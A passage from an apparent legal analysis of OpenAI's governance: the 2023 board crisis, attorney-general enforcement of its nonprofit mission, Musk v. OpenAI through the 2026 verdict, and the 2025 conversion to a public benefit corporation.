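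The directors lost to people with much weaker legal rights. On Sunday night Microsoft, which had no vote, offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI laboratory. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had changed sides. If they had all left, the nonprofit would still have owned the manager of OpenAI Global, but the company would have had almost no staff.

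On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, credits Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" with his return, and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

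The share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to sign the letter. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* says their protest might have meant more if they had not stood to gain from the company's valuation. But the letter doesn't prove that they preferred profit to the mission, because they may have thought the company would serve the mission better under Altman.

The directors also weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Some witnesses in Musk's case blamed the board's lawyers, but *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reported that outside experts were more inclined to blame poor governance. The board might have prevailed with the same legal powers if it had explained its reasons and lined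 up a successor the staff would accept.

In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors with backgrounds mainly in large companies and philanthropy. Campbell testified that she had worried when the two independent directors were replaced, because their successors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The nonprofit still had the legal power to remove Altman, but most of the directors who had used that power had left the board.

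## What state attorneys general can enforce

When a charity's directors neglect its mission, the state attorney general is the person most likely to have standing to sue them. Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates.

### Why the public cannot sue

American courts don't let most members of the public sue to enforce a charity's purpose, because charities would otherwise face endless lawsuits from people who disagreed about what that purpose required. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law quoted by the Dauphin County Bar Association, limits suits to enforce a charitable trust to public officers, fellow trustees, the person who created the trust and people with a "special interest" in it. Although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, someone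 who hopes to benefit from safe AGI in the same way as everyone else has no special interest in the mission-priority clause.

The legal scholar Brody traces the attorney general's enforcement role to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Jennings as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity".

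### Powers in Delaware and California

Delaware's attorney general relies mainly on judge-made common law. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the Delaware Supreme Court treated the attorney general as a usual party to any suit over the running of a charitable trust. The attorney general's power extends to disputes over who controls a charity. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Chancellor Marvel heard a suit that the attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate had filed together to settle who should run the institute.

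In California, *Government Code section 12598* (Public.Law) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and for making charities comply with their founding documents. The attorney general may investigate transactions and relationships under *California § 12588* (Counsel Stack) and go to court to secure compliance under *Government Code section 12591* (Public.Law). In an agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) took the position that these powers cover out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

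The main remedies are in California's *Corporations Code section 5142* (Public.Law), which allows suits to stop a breach of charitable trust, correct it or obtain damages. The legislature wrote that section for California nonprofit corporations, so it may not apply in full to a Delaware one.

The section also protects people who do business with charities. According to FindLaw, a court may cancel or block a contract only if every party to it is in the case, the result is fair, and no party paid in good faith without actual notice of the trust restriction. An investor that had signed an agreement that opened with OpenAI's mission paragraph could hardly claim not to know the charity's purpose. The clause might therefore help the state show notice, even if it imposed no duty on the managers.

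### The "special duty" in *Oberly v. Kirby*

The leading Delaware case on charity directors' duties concerned a family foundation that Fred M. Kirby set up in 1931. By 1985, about 80 percent of its assets were shares in Alleghany, a company chaired by his grandson Fred, who also ran the foundation. Tax law required the foundation to sell most of the shares, so it swapped them with Alleghany for American Express shares at market prices. All four of the foundation's directors were Kirbys with large personal holdings in Alleghany.

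Attorney General Charles Oberly challenged the swap as unfair to the foundation. He asked the court to appoint enough independent directors to end the family's control, and to apply the strict rules for trustees, which all but forbid self-dealing. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Justice Walsh instead applied the more flexible rules of corporate law because the founder had set up a corporation rather than a trust.

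But Walsh added that people who control a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They have no legal power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, even if independent directors approve it. With that approval, though, the attorney general would probably have the burden of proof. Courts can also remove a disloyal charity director, particularly if the people who would otherwise do so are close to that director.

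Oberly lost. The judges found that the foundation had received more for its shares than any other buyer was likely to pay. They also held that courts cannot second-guess "the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by a charity's directors.

Fred had been the foundation's only member for eleven years, a clear breach of its certificate, which required at least three members, who elected the directors. The court believed a timely suit to make him appoint others would have succeeded. By the time of the case he had appointed his wife and children, so the court had no appointments left to order.

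### From the nonprofit's directors to the clause

An attorney general who wanted to enforce OpenAI's clause before October 2025 would have had to go through the nonprofit:

1. The attorney general supervises the nonprofit's directors, who have the special duty to advance its mission.
2. The directors control OpenAI GP LLC, the manager, because the nonprofit owns all of it.
3. The manager runs OpenAI Global under an operating agreement that ranks the mission above profit.

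In the earlier example of a model that can help people attack electricity grids, the attorney general would sue the nonprofit's directors for failing to use their control, rather than suing OpenAI Global for breaking its operating agreement. She would ask a judge to make the directors order a delay or to remove them from the board. The clause matters because without it, the manager could object that a costly delay would be disloyal to investors, and the directors could tell the attorney general that they had no lawful way to impose one.

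An attorney general who sues a company directly because a charity owns shares in it may lack standing. In a 1980 New York case published by Leagle, the attorney general sued a business corporation on that basis, alleging breaches of fiduciary duty and seeking to make it pay dividends. The court ruled that he lacked standing to sue on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries in those circumstances. The decision doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California, but it suggests that an attorney general's power over a charity does not automatically extend to the companies it invests in.

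### The argument that two parts made the mission enforceable

The May 2025 Not for Private Gain letter to Bonta and Jennings argued that OpenAI's mission was legally enforceable because the operating agreement put the mission first and the nonprofit had full management control of the company. The attorneys general could supervise the nonprofit's board, and that board could direct everything the company did, so their authority reached the company too.

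The letter responded to OpenAI's plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI had just agreed that the nonprofit would keep some form of control. The letter argued that control would not be enough if the mission no longer ranked above profit. The nonprofit might dismiss directors who had favoured profit, but their replacements would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission and might feel bound to make the same choice.

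Keeping the mission ranked above investor returns would also fail if the nonprofit lost control. If the nonprofit became an ordinary stockholder and its board could no longer order a delay, an attorney general could not fault the board for failing to order one. The authors therefore asked for a primary duty to the mission in the new company's certificate, and for either strong nonprofit powers or some other independent enforcer.

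The first part of the letter's argument relies on a generous reading of the clause, that it changed the company's fiduciary duties to match the nonprofit's. The published wording does not mention fiduciary duties. The argument would still hold if the clause only protected the manager from investors' claims. The nonprofit's directors already have a duty to the mission under charity law, so the manager needs only the freedom to carry out their orders without breaching a duty to investors.

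### Obstacles to a lawsuit

The attorney general is not a party to the operating agreement and so cannot sue for breach of contract. The case would have to be about the nonprofit directors' conduct, and the breadth of the mission would help the directors defend it. In the electricity-grid example, the directors could defend the release with the same arguments as the managers, and a judge who may not second-guess the wisdom of their decision would probably accept an honest explanation. The attorney general would have a better chance if the directors had never considered the danger, had a personal stake in the launch, or had sold the charity's assets too cheaply.

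Few of these cases are likely to reach a judge. The California Attorney General (2022) told the state's supreme court that the office supervises "well over 100,000 organizations". Wright (2026) reports that in a Delaware case, *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, the director of consumer protection appeared for the attorney general in a dispute over when a widow had become director of her late husband's foundation. Oberly had complained that charities' beneficiaries depended on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh answered that Delaware law unambiguously gives that official the responsibility.

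The attorney general's interests may also differ from humanity's. Californians elect their attorney general, and the October 2025 agreement includes a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, which benefits Californians more than anyone else.

Even when an operating agreement is secret, an attorney general can demand a copy. It is harder to notice that something is wrong. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review of OpenAI in October 2024 in response to news that it planned to restructure. *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that Elon Musk and his fellow plaintiffs complained that the state had already "dropped the regulatory ball".

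The attorney general also controls whether a private person, known as a relator, can sue in California's name, which would save the office some of the work. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for relator status, and the state refused in April 2025. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the state explained in its refusal letter that a relator should generally have no personal stake, whereas Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for his own use.

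### Public Citizen's petition

Anyone can ask an attorney general to act. On January 9, 2024, seven weeks after Altman's return, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) asked Bonta to investigate whether he should seek the dissolution of OpenAI's nonprofit. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, argued that the for-profit company now appeared to control the charity, citing Microsoft's new observer seat and the way Altman had been reinstated. He acknowledged that the facts were incomplete and that OpenAI's structure was unclear to outsiders.

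Public Citizen quoted the mission-priority clause mainly to show how much the nonprofit's control was worth. It argued that a buyer of that control could drop the clause and run the company for profit, so the buyer should pay far more than the usual premium for control. Under its proposal, the money would go to independent charities working on AI ethics and safety. Public Citizen modeled this on Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. The state required the insurer to give more than $3 billion to health foundations.

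This remedy would have preserved the charity's wealth but ended its control of OpenAI. The letter relied on California's rules for dissolving nonprofits, but a state can normally dissolve only its own corporations, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. California could still act to protect the nonprofit's assets.

In Public Citizen's second letter, *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*, Weissman pointed to reports that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. OpenAI had called the arrangement temporary. Public Citizen cited the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders in a third letter, which it announced in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*. In October 2024, Weissman estimated that control of the company was worth at least $30 billion.

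On December 6, 2024, Bonta's office sent OpenAI a letter asking for its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an account of how it would transfer them out of the nonprofit. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office called this part of an ongoing investigation and would not say whether OpenAI had replied by the January 8 deadline.

The petition may have helped, but the timing suggests the restructuring mattered more. Eleven months had passed since Public Citizen's first letter, and only about three since Reuters reported OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control. Meta, a competitor, also wrote to Bonta that December to oppose the plan. Bonta did not ask a court to dissolve the nonprofit.

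### Results without a judgment

Attorneys general can get results without winning a lawsuit, because a charity planning a major transaction has good reason to want their consent first. Delaware Attorney General Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine OpenAI's plan. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that she disclosed her investigation in a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

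OpenAI could not be sure of winning if the states sued. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that OpenAI's plan would abandon the charity's purpose. A court normally lets a charity change its purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new one must be as close to it as possible. Investors' dislike of nonprofit control was unlikely to meet that test.

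An attorney general could also put pressure on OpenAI just by threatening a long case, because delay was expensive. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI disclosed that some investors could demand their money back, with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by Attorneys General Jennings of Delaware and Bonta of California. That is the department's own account, and OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and public criticism. But both attorneys general withheld their consent until October, when OpenAI accepted further conditions on safety and control. Neither needed a court ruling to obtain those conditions.

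This kind of pressure works best when a charity wants something from the state. A company does not need an attorney general's consent to launch a product or cut its safety budget. The two officials sent OpenAI a letter about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers during the review, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to listen then, because the officials were still deciding whether to oppose its restructuring.

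An attorney general's consent can also hinder challenges to a transaction. Walsh wrote that an attorney general who fails to challenge a charity's self-interested transaction effectively ratifies it for the beneficiaries. Bonta reserved his rights in the October agreement, but OpenAI soon used the two states' approval against Musk, another challenger. MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* reported that OpenAI argued he was trying to "usurp" the states' authority.

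Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The attorneys general had preserved the directors' power over OpenAI, but if the directors didn't use it, the states would have to investigate again or sue.

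## A donor's attempt to enforce the mission in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk took OpenAI to court over its mission as a donor, though neither attorney general did. He had co-founded the charity in 2015 and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in Oakland, California, alleging that they had used his gifts to build a for-profit business that had abandoned the charity's purpose. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, but the judge had already ruled that a donor could bring such a case.

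### Why Musk sued as a donor

Musk could not sue under the operating agreement because he was not a party to it. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a 2022 text message in which Altman reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company and that he hadn't wanted it. Had he accepted the equity, he could have tried to enforce the mission-priority clause as an owner.

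Musk had also lost the ability to sue as a director when he left the board. California lets a charity's current directors, but not its former ones, sue over misuse of its assets, as OpenAI (2025) pointed out in its motion for summary judgment, which asked the judge to decide the main claims without a trial. The state had also refused to let him sue in its name.

Musk's 26 original claims included breach of an alleged founding agreement. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, and in October 2025 Musk dropped a related claim about an implied contract. At trial he acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on the founding mission and on the charity's corporate charter.

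A charitable trust claim does not need a contract. In her January 2026 ruling on OpenAI's motion, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers listed three requirements: an intention to create a trust, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. If Musk's gifts created such a trust, OpenAI had to use the money for the purposes he had attached to it, regardless of what it later agreed with investors.

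Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million towards its office rent until September 2020. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it would share its technology freely.

Neither condition is the same as ranking the mission above profit; a company could, for example, put its mission first and still keep its technology secret. Musk had also given about three-quarters of the money by the time he left the board, which was six months before the earliest known draft of the mission-priority clause. His lawsuit therefore tested whether a donor could enforce the charity's original commitments, and the clause was relevant mainly as evidence of what he knew.

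### Standing for himself but not for the nonprofit

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's three derivative claims because he lacked standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) recounted in a filing shortly before the trial. Musk had not been directly affiliated with OpenAI for several years, so she considered instead whether he had his own interest in the charity's assets.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing as a settlor (a person who creates a trust) for the purposes of OpenAI's motion to dismiss. In a footnote to her order, she cited a "modern trend" toward letting settlors sue. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, published in 1959, expressly denied settlors the right to enforce a charitable trust, but the third edition lists them among the people who can sue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are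 true, so she had not decided that a trust existed.

In the same order, she refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case went on. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, and that he had not shown he was likely to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered him an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Fortune (2025) reported her view that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs".

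### Gifts through intermediaries and gifts without conditions

OpenAI argued that Musk had never given it the money. His first gifts went to YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Such a fund owns the money that donors put into it. Donors can advise it on which charities to support, but the fund doesn't have to follow their advice.

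OpenAI argued that Musk had taken a tax deduction for giving up control and could not sue as if he had kept it. It relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue his fund over its fees.

Gonzalez Rogers found Pinkert's case different from Musk's. Pinkert had never reserved a right to advise on the money that paid the fees. Musk had advised his funds to give to OpenAI, and no one identified a time when they hadn't followed that advice. Musk was also suing the charity that received the money, not the fund that passed it on. She wrote that if using an intermediary ended a donor's standing, a "large swath" of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

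OpenAI's second argument was that Musk had attached no specific restriction to his gifts. Under the third Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI's tax filings reported no restricted gifts. The conditions Musk's lawyers listed also repeated promises OpenAI had already made in its certificate of incorporation, its Charter and other public documents.

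This argument has some force. If a charity's published purposes counted as a special condition of each donor's gift, almost anyone who had given $20 could sue over how the charity was run, and the rule that keeps the public from suing charities would give them little protection.

Gonzalez Rogers answered that a condition can match what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital for medical research still creates a trust, even though such research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. She left the question of whether Musk had attached his two conditions for trial.

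Musk's testimony helped OpenAI somewhat. Asked whether a lawyer had set terms for his donations, he replied, "No, but it was obviously started as a nonprofit", according to The Verge's *We're still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet*. He sounds more like a donor who trusted the charity's general purposes than one who negotiated a restriction.

OpenAI also argued that under California law donors can sue only if they kept a right to get the property back, which Musk had not. The judge relied on a 2005 case in which a California appeals court let a donor sue without such a right. That donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and if the university broke the conditions of the gift, the money was to go to another medical school.

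Finally, the parties disputed whether section 5142 of California's Corporations Code covered a Delaware charity. OpenAI argued that no court had ever applied it to a charity incorporated outside California. Gonzalez Rogers applied it to OpenAI, which had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in the state. Her reading could help California's attorney general, who uses the same section, although a federal trial judge's view of state law does not bind California's courts.

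### What Musk asked the court to order

Musk had standing to sue, but it was less clear what remedy a donor could seek. According to OpenAI, the only remedy he named in January 2026 was for the nonprofit to hand over more than $100 billion in wrongful gains to Musk himself. That would have taken a large part of the wealth of the charity whose purpose he said he was protecting.

On April 7, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request so that the gains would go to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, undo the October 2025 restructuring, and order the nonprofit and its for-profit companies to honour their original commitments. His proposal would have given the court continuing authority over future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions.

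Such an order would have gone further than any mission-priority clause. In the earlier example of a model that can help people attack electricity grids, the managers might have had to defend releasing it to a judge who could punish disobedience as contempt of court. OpenAI objected that no court could manage a company in this way, and that the order would take over the role of the two attorneys general.

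OpenAI also objected that money for the nonprofit was a derivative remedy, which the judge had already ruled out. A charity can argue that a donor has no right to sue on its behalf, but a donor who asks for the money himself appears to be draining the charity. The professorship case suggests a narrower request, that the recipient use the gift as agreed. But OpenAI had presumably spent Musk's $38 million years earlier, so an order to use it properly would have come too late to change much.

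### The investor warning as evidence

The donation warning entered the case through a four-page draft term sheet for the new partnership. Some accounts date the term sheet to August 2017, but the trial exhibit is an email from August 2018, and the ruling on FindLaw gives the day as August 31. The later date also fits the timeline better, since the founders were still negotiating how much control Musk would have in August 2017, and OpenAI formed the partnership in September 2018.

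The purple box with the warning was at the top of the document. According to Field, the rest covered planned revenue, commercial uses of the technology, fundraising and fiduciary duties. It included an early version of the mission-priority clause, which referred to "our duty" without making clear whether the partnership or its general partner would owe that duty.

Under the draft term sheet, the duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". This went further than the notices in the later LLC agreements, which don't mention fiduciary duties. It addressed the duty of loyalty that the directors might otherwise have owed investors by default, but it did not expressly free the general partner from that duty. The final terms may have differed, but this provision is a clue to what the unpublished Section 6.4 may contain.

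Musk did not reply. On March 6, 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement and wrote that all investors "are clear that they should never expect a profit". His statement was stronger than the one in the warning box, which was only that investors might see no return. Four months later, Microsoft negotiated the first of its multibillion-dollar payout caps.

The warning mattered because of the deadline for suing. Musk had three years to bring a charitable trust claim, starting when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. He filed in August 2024, so he was too late if that period began before August 2021. He had two years to bring his unjust enrichment claim, which alleged that OpenAI had unfairly kept the benefit of his gifts.

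Musk could use the warning to explain why he had not sued earlier. If OpenAI told investors to think of their money as a donation and accept that the mission came first, a donor had little reason to suspect it was abandoning the mission. His lawyers made this kind of argument about Altman's message of March 2019, which they cited as an example of OpenAI's lack of openness.

OpenAI read the same document as notice that a for-profit company was coming. A charity does not need to warn donors that they may not see a return. The box was addressed to investors, and the pages below it described how the business would earn money. Birchall, Musk's money manager, understood it that way. He wrote to Zilis, who also worked for Musk, that it was "kinda hard to push a narrative" in which investors were not very focused on returns, according to Lopatto (2026).

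Musk's testimony made it harder to argue that the term sheet had reassured him. "I didn't read the whole document," he told OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026). In an earlier deposition, he had said several times that he did not think he had read it or looked at it closely. Not reading it was also a poor defence against the deadline for suing, which depends on what a reasonable person in his position would have found out.

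Musk had a better argument about what the term sheet and the announcement left out. After creating the partnership, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. The investors' cap was so high that profits had to pass $250 billion before the nonprofit received what was left over. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either fact. Musk testified that he accepted a nonprofit with a capped for-profit arm, but someone could reasonably accept a small for-profit arm without agreeing to move nearly everything into it.

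She therefore left it to a jury to choose between the two sides' competing accounts of when Musk knew or should have known.

### The verdict on timing

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports both sides' arguments about whether Musk sued too late. OpenAI argued that his claims had expired because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was formed in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the caps on profit.

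The 2023 deal did not remove Microsoft's cap outright, but the cap's yearly increases would have taken it from $60 billion to more than $370 billion in ten years. Musk's claim that 2023 was a turning point was therefore plausible, but much of what he knew came earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk the draft term sheet |
| March 2019 | Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in the for-profit arm |
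| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, and writes publicly that OpenAI "is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| August 2021 | Cut-off for claims with a three-year deadline |
| August 2022 | Cut-off for claims with a two-year deadline |
| October 2022 | Musk texts Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation: "This is a bait and switch" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
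| August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit |

Musk's public comment of September 2020 probably hurt his case more than the term sheet did. He could say he had not read the term sheet, but he wrote the comment himself, 11 months before the first cut-off.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Their finding applied to Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and to his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached her own conclusion, but she accepted its finding the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Fortune (2026).

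The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody knows how much weight they put on the investor warning. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether he had attached conditions to them, or whether OpenAI had broken any. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared the for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Savitt replied after the verdict that OpenAI was still a mission-driven nonprofit. The jury did not have to resolve that dispute, and no court ruled on what the mission-priority clause required.

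When a charity changes gradually, a donor in Musk's position may struggle to decide when to sue, and the clause makes that decision harder. If he had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that its investors had just agreed to put the mission first, and he would have had little evidence that it was doing anything else. By the time OpenAI had built a large commercial business, he had known about the for-profit company for years, so a lawsuit may have been too late.

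Musk was also an unusual donor because he could afford years of litigation and owned xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Savitt called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival. That motive did not deprive Musk of standing, but it gave OpenAI a simple explanation for why he had sued only after the company became successful. A donor without a competing business would be harder to attack this way but would have less reason to pay for a lawsuit.

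### The appeal

Musk announced in a post the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the result a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder (2026). He argued in the same post, also quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, that the decision set a precedent for looting charities. The decision did not directly set that precedent, because the jury's finding concerned what one donor knew and when. The finding would not bind an attorney general, or another donor who learned of a breach later.

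It is unclear how far the appeal had progressed by December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would find it difficult, because the date on which he should have known was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. If he won a new trial, OpenAI could again dispute whether a donor has standing, and her ruling on that point is still only one trial judge's interpretation of California law.

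## How the clause can be changed, and what replaced it in 2025

OpenAI replaced its mission-priority clause before a jury heard Musk's case. Delaware law lets the owners of an LLC remove such a clause by amending the operating agreement, merging the company with another, or converting it into a different kind of entity.

### Amendment, merger and conversion

Under section 18-302 of Delaware's LLC statute, an operating agreement can set the procedure for its own amendment. If it does, the members must follow that procedure, which might let the manager change any term alone or might require every investor's consent. If it doesn't, all the members must approve an amendment, so a member with a tiny stake can block a change.

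A merger needs less agreement than an ordinary amendment that requires everyone's consent. Unless the operating agreement provides otherwise, members entitled to more than half of the profits can approve a merger, even with a shell company they set up for the purpose. Under section 18-209, the merger terms can include a new operating agreement for the surviving company. That agreement takes effect even if an ordinary amendment would have needed unanimous consent, unless the old amendment procedure expressly covered mergers. A unanimity rule that doesn't mention mergers is therefore weak protection for a mission-priority clause.

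A conversion changes a company's legal form but leaves its property, debts and contracts with outsiders in place. An LLC that becomes a corporation replaces its operating agreement with a certificate of incorporation and bylaws, and the old clause disappears unless someone writes it into the new documents. Section 18-216 applies the operating agreement's rule for approving conversions or, if there is none, its rule for approving mergers. If the agreement covers neither, members entitled to more than half of the profits decide.

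These defaults are dangerous for a charity that controls the company but has a small share of its profits. Suppose the charity owns the manager but is entitled to only 2 percent of the profits, about the stake that Reuters reported for OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023. If the operating agreement did not mention mergers, the investors with the other 98 percent could use a merger to delete the clause and install a new manager over the charity's objection. A careful lawyer would require the charity's consent for every way of changing the clause. OpenAI's lawyers probably did, but OpenAI Global's rules on amendments and mergers are not public.

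The mission's beneficiaries have no vote on any of these changes. Delaware allows an agreement to require approval from someone who is not a party to it, so OpenAI could have given an independent body a veto, but the published pages do not show one. A court would be unlikely to imply a veto. The CityMD doctors asked for a limit on amendments and were refused.

The beneficiaries had to rely instead on charity law and the two attorneys general who enforce it. OpenAI negotiated with their offices for nearly a year before it converted, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the nonprofit's board approved the final terms unanimously.

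On October 28, 2025, the for-profit LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26 percent of the new company's stock. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

### OpenAI's case for the change

In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI argued that its 2019 structure had come to threaten its mission. GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, and costs were still rising. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary, easily understood equity. The money it did raise came on condition that it change its structure soon. OpenAI warned that if it fell behind,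 a few powerful people and companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

These complaints explain why OpenAI wanted to end the cap on returns and issue conventional stock, but not why the mission had to lose its priority. A corporation can sell ordinary stock under a certificate that ranks the mission first. OpenAI came closer to an explanation elsewhere in the letter, where it wrote that the new structure would "provide accountability to investors and other stakeholders". Under the old agreement, investors had accepted that the company had no obligation to make a profit for them.

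OpenAI also promised Bonta that the nonprofit would stay in control. The nonprofit would appoint all of the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The company would need the nonprofit's consent for a sale or a change in its mission.

### The critics' case against balancing

A PBC's certificate names a public benefit, which for OpenAI Group is its mission. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The section does not rank the three. A director meets this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

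This standard protects directors who favour the mission almost as well as the old clause did. If OpenAI Group's board gave public hospitals free use of its models at a cost of $1 billion, a stockholder who sued would have little chance of winning. But the board would be just as well protected if it refused the hospitals in order to keep the $1 billion. Under the operating agreement, a critic of that refusal could at least have argued that the managers had broken the contract by putting profit above the mission.

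Not For Private Gain called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion when it converted, so 2 percent was about $10 billion of stock. By May 2025, more than a decade after Delaware created the form, there was no reported case of stockholders enforcing a PBC's mission. Large stockholders also have the same financial reason not to sue that OpenAI's earlier investors had.

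The threshold will fall sharply if OpenAI lists its stock on an exchange, which its finance chief has told employees will happen in 2027 or sooner. Stockholders of a listed PBC need to own only $2 million of stock between them to meet the threshold. A group of former employees or a charitable foundation might own that much and care more about the mission than the share price.

Even then, a plaintiff would have little guidance on what the balance requires because, as Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Delaware's courts have not defined it. He interviewed Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns stock in the clothing company Patagonia, a well-known PBC. Curtis worried that directors can shield almost any decision from scrutiny by citing several competing aims.

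The critics also doubted that the nonprofit would have as much control by choosing a corporation's directors as it had by managing the LLC. Not For Private Gain quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's description of stockholders' control as "often latent and indirect".

If a PBC's directors strike the wrong balance, the attorneys general can do little about it directly. Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue, but section 367 reserves lawsuits over the balance for stockholders. An attorney general would have to act through the Foundation, so the Foundation's powers over the company became the main subject of the negotiations.

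### The terms of October 2025

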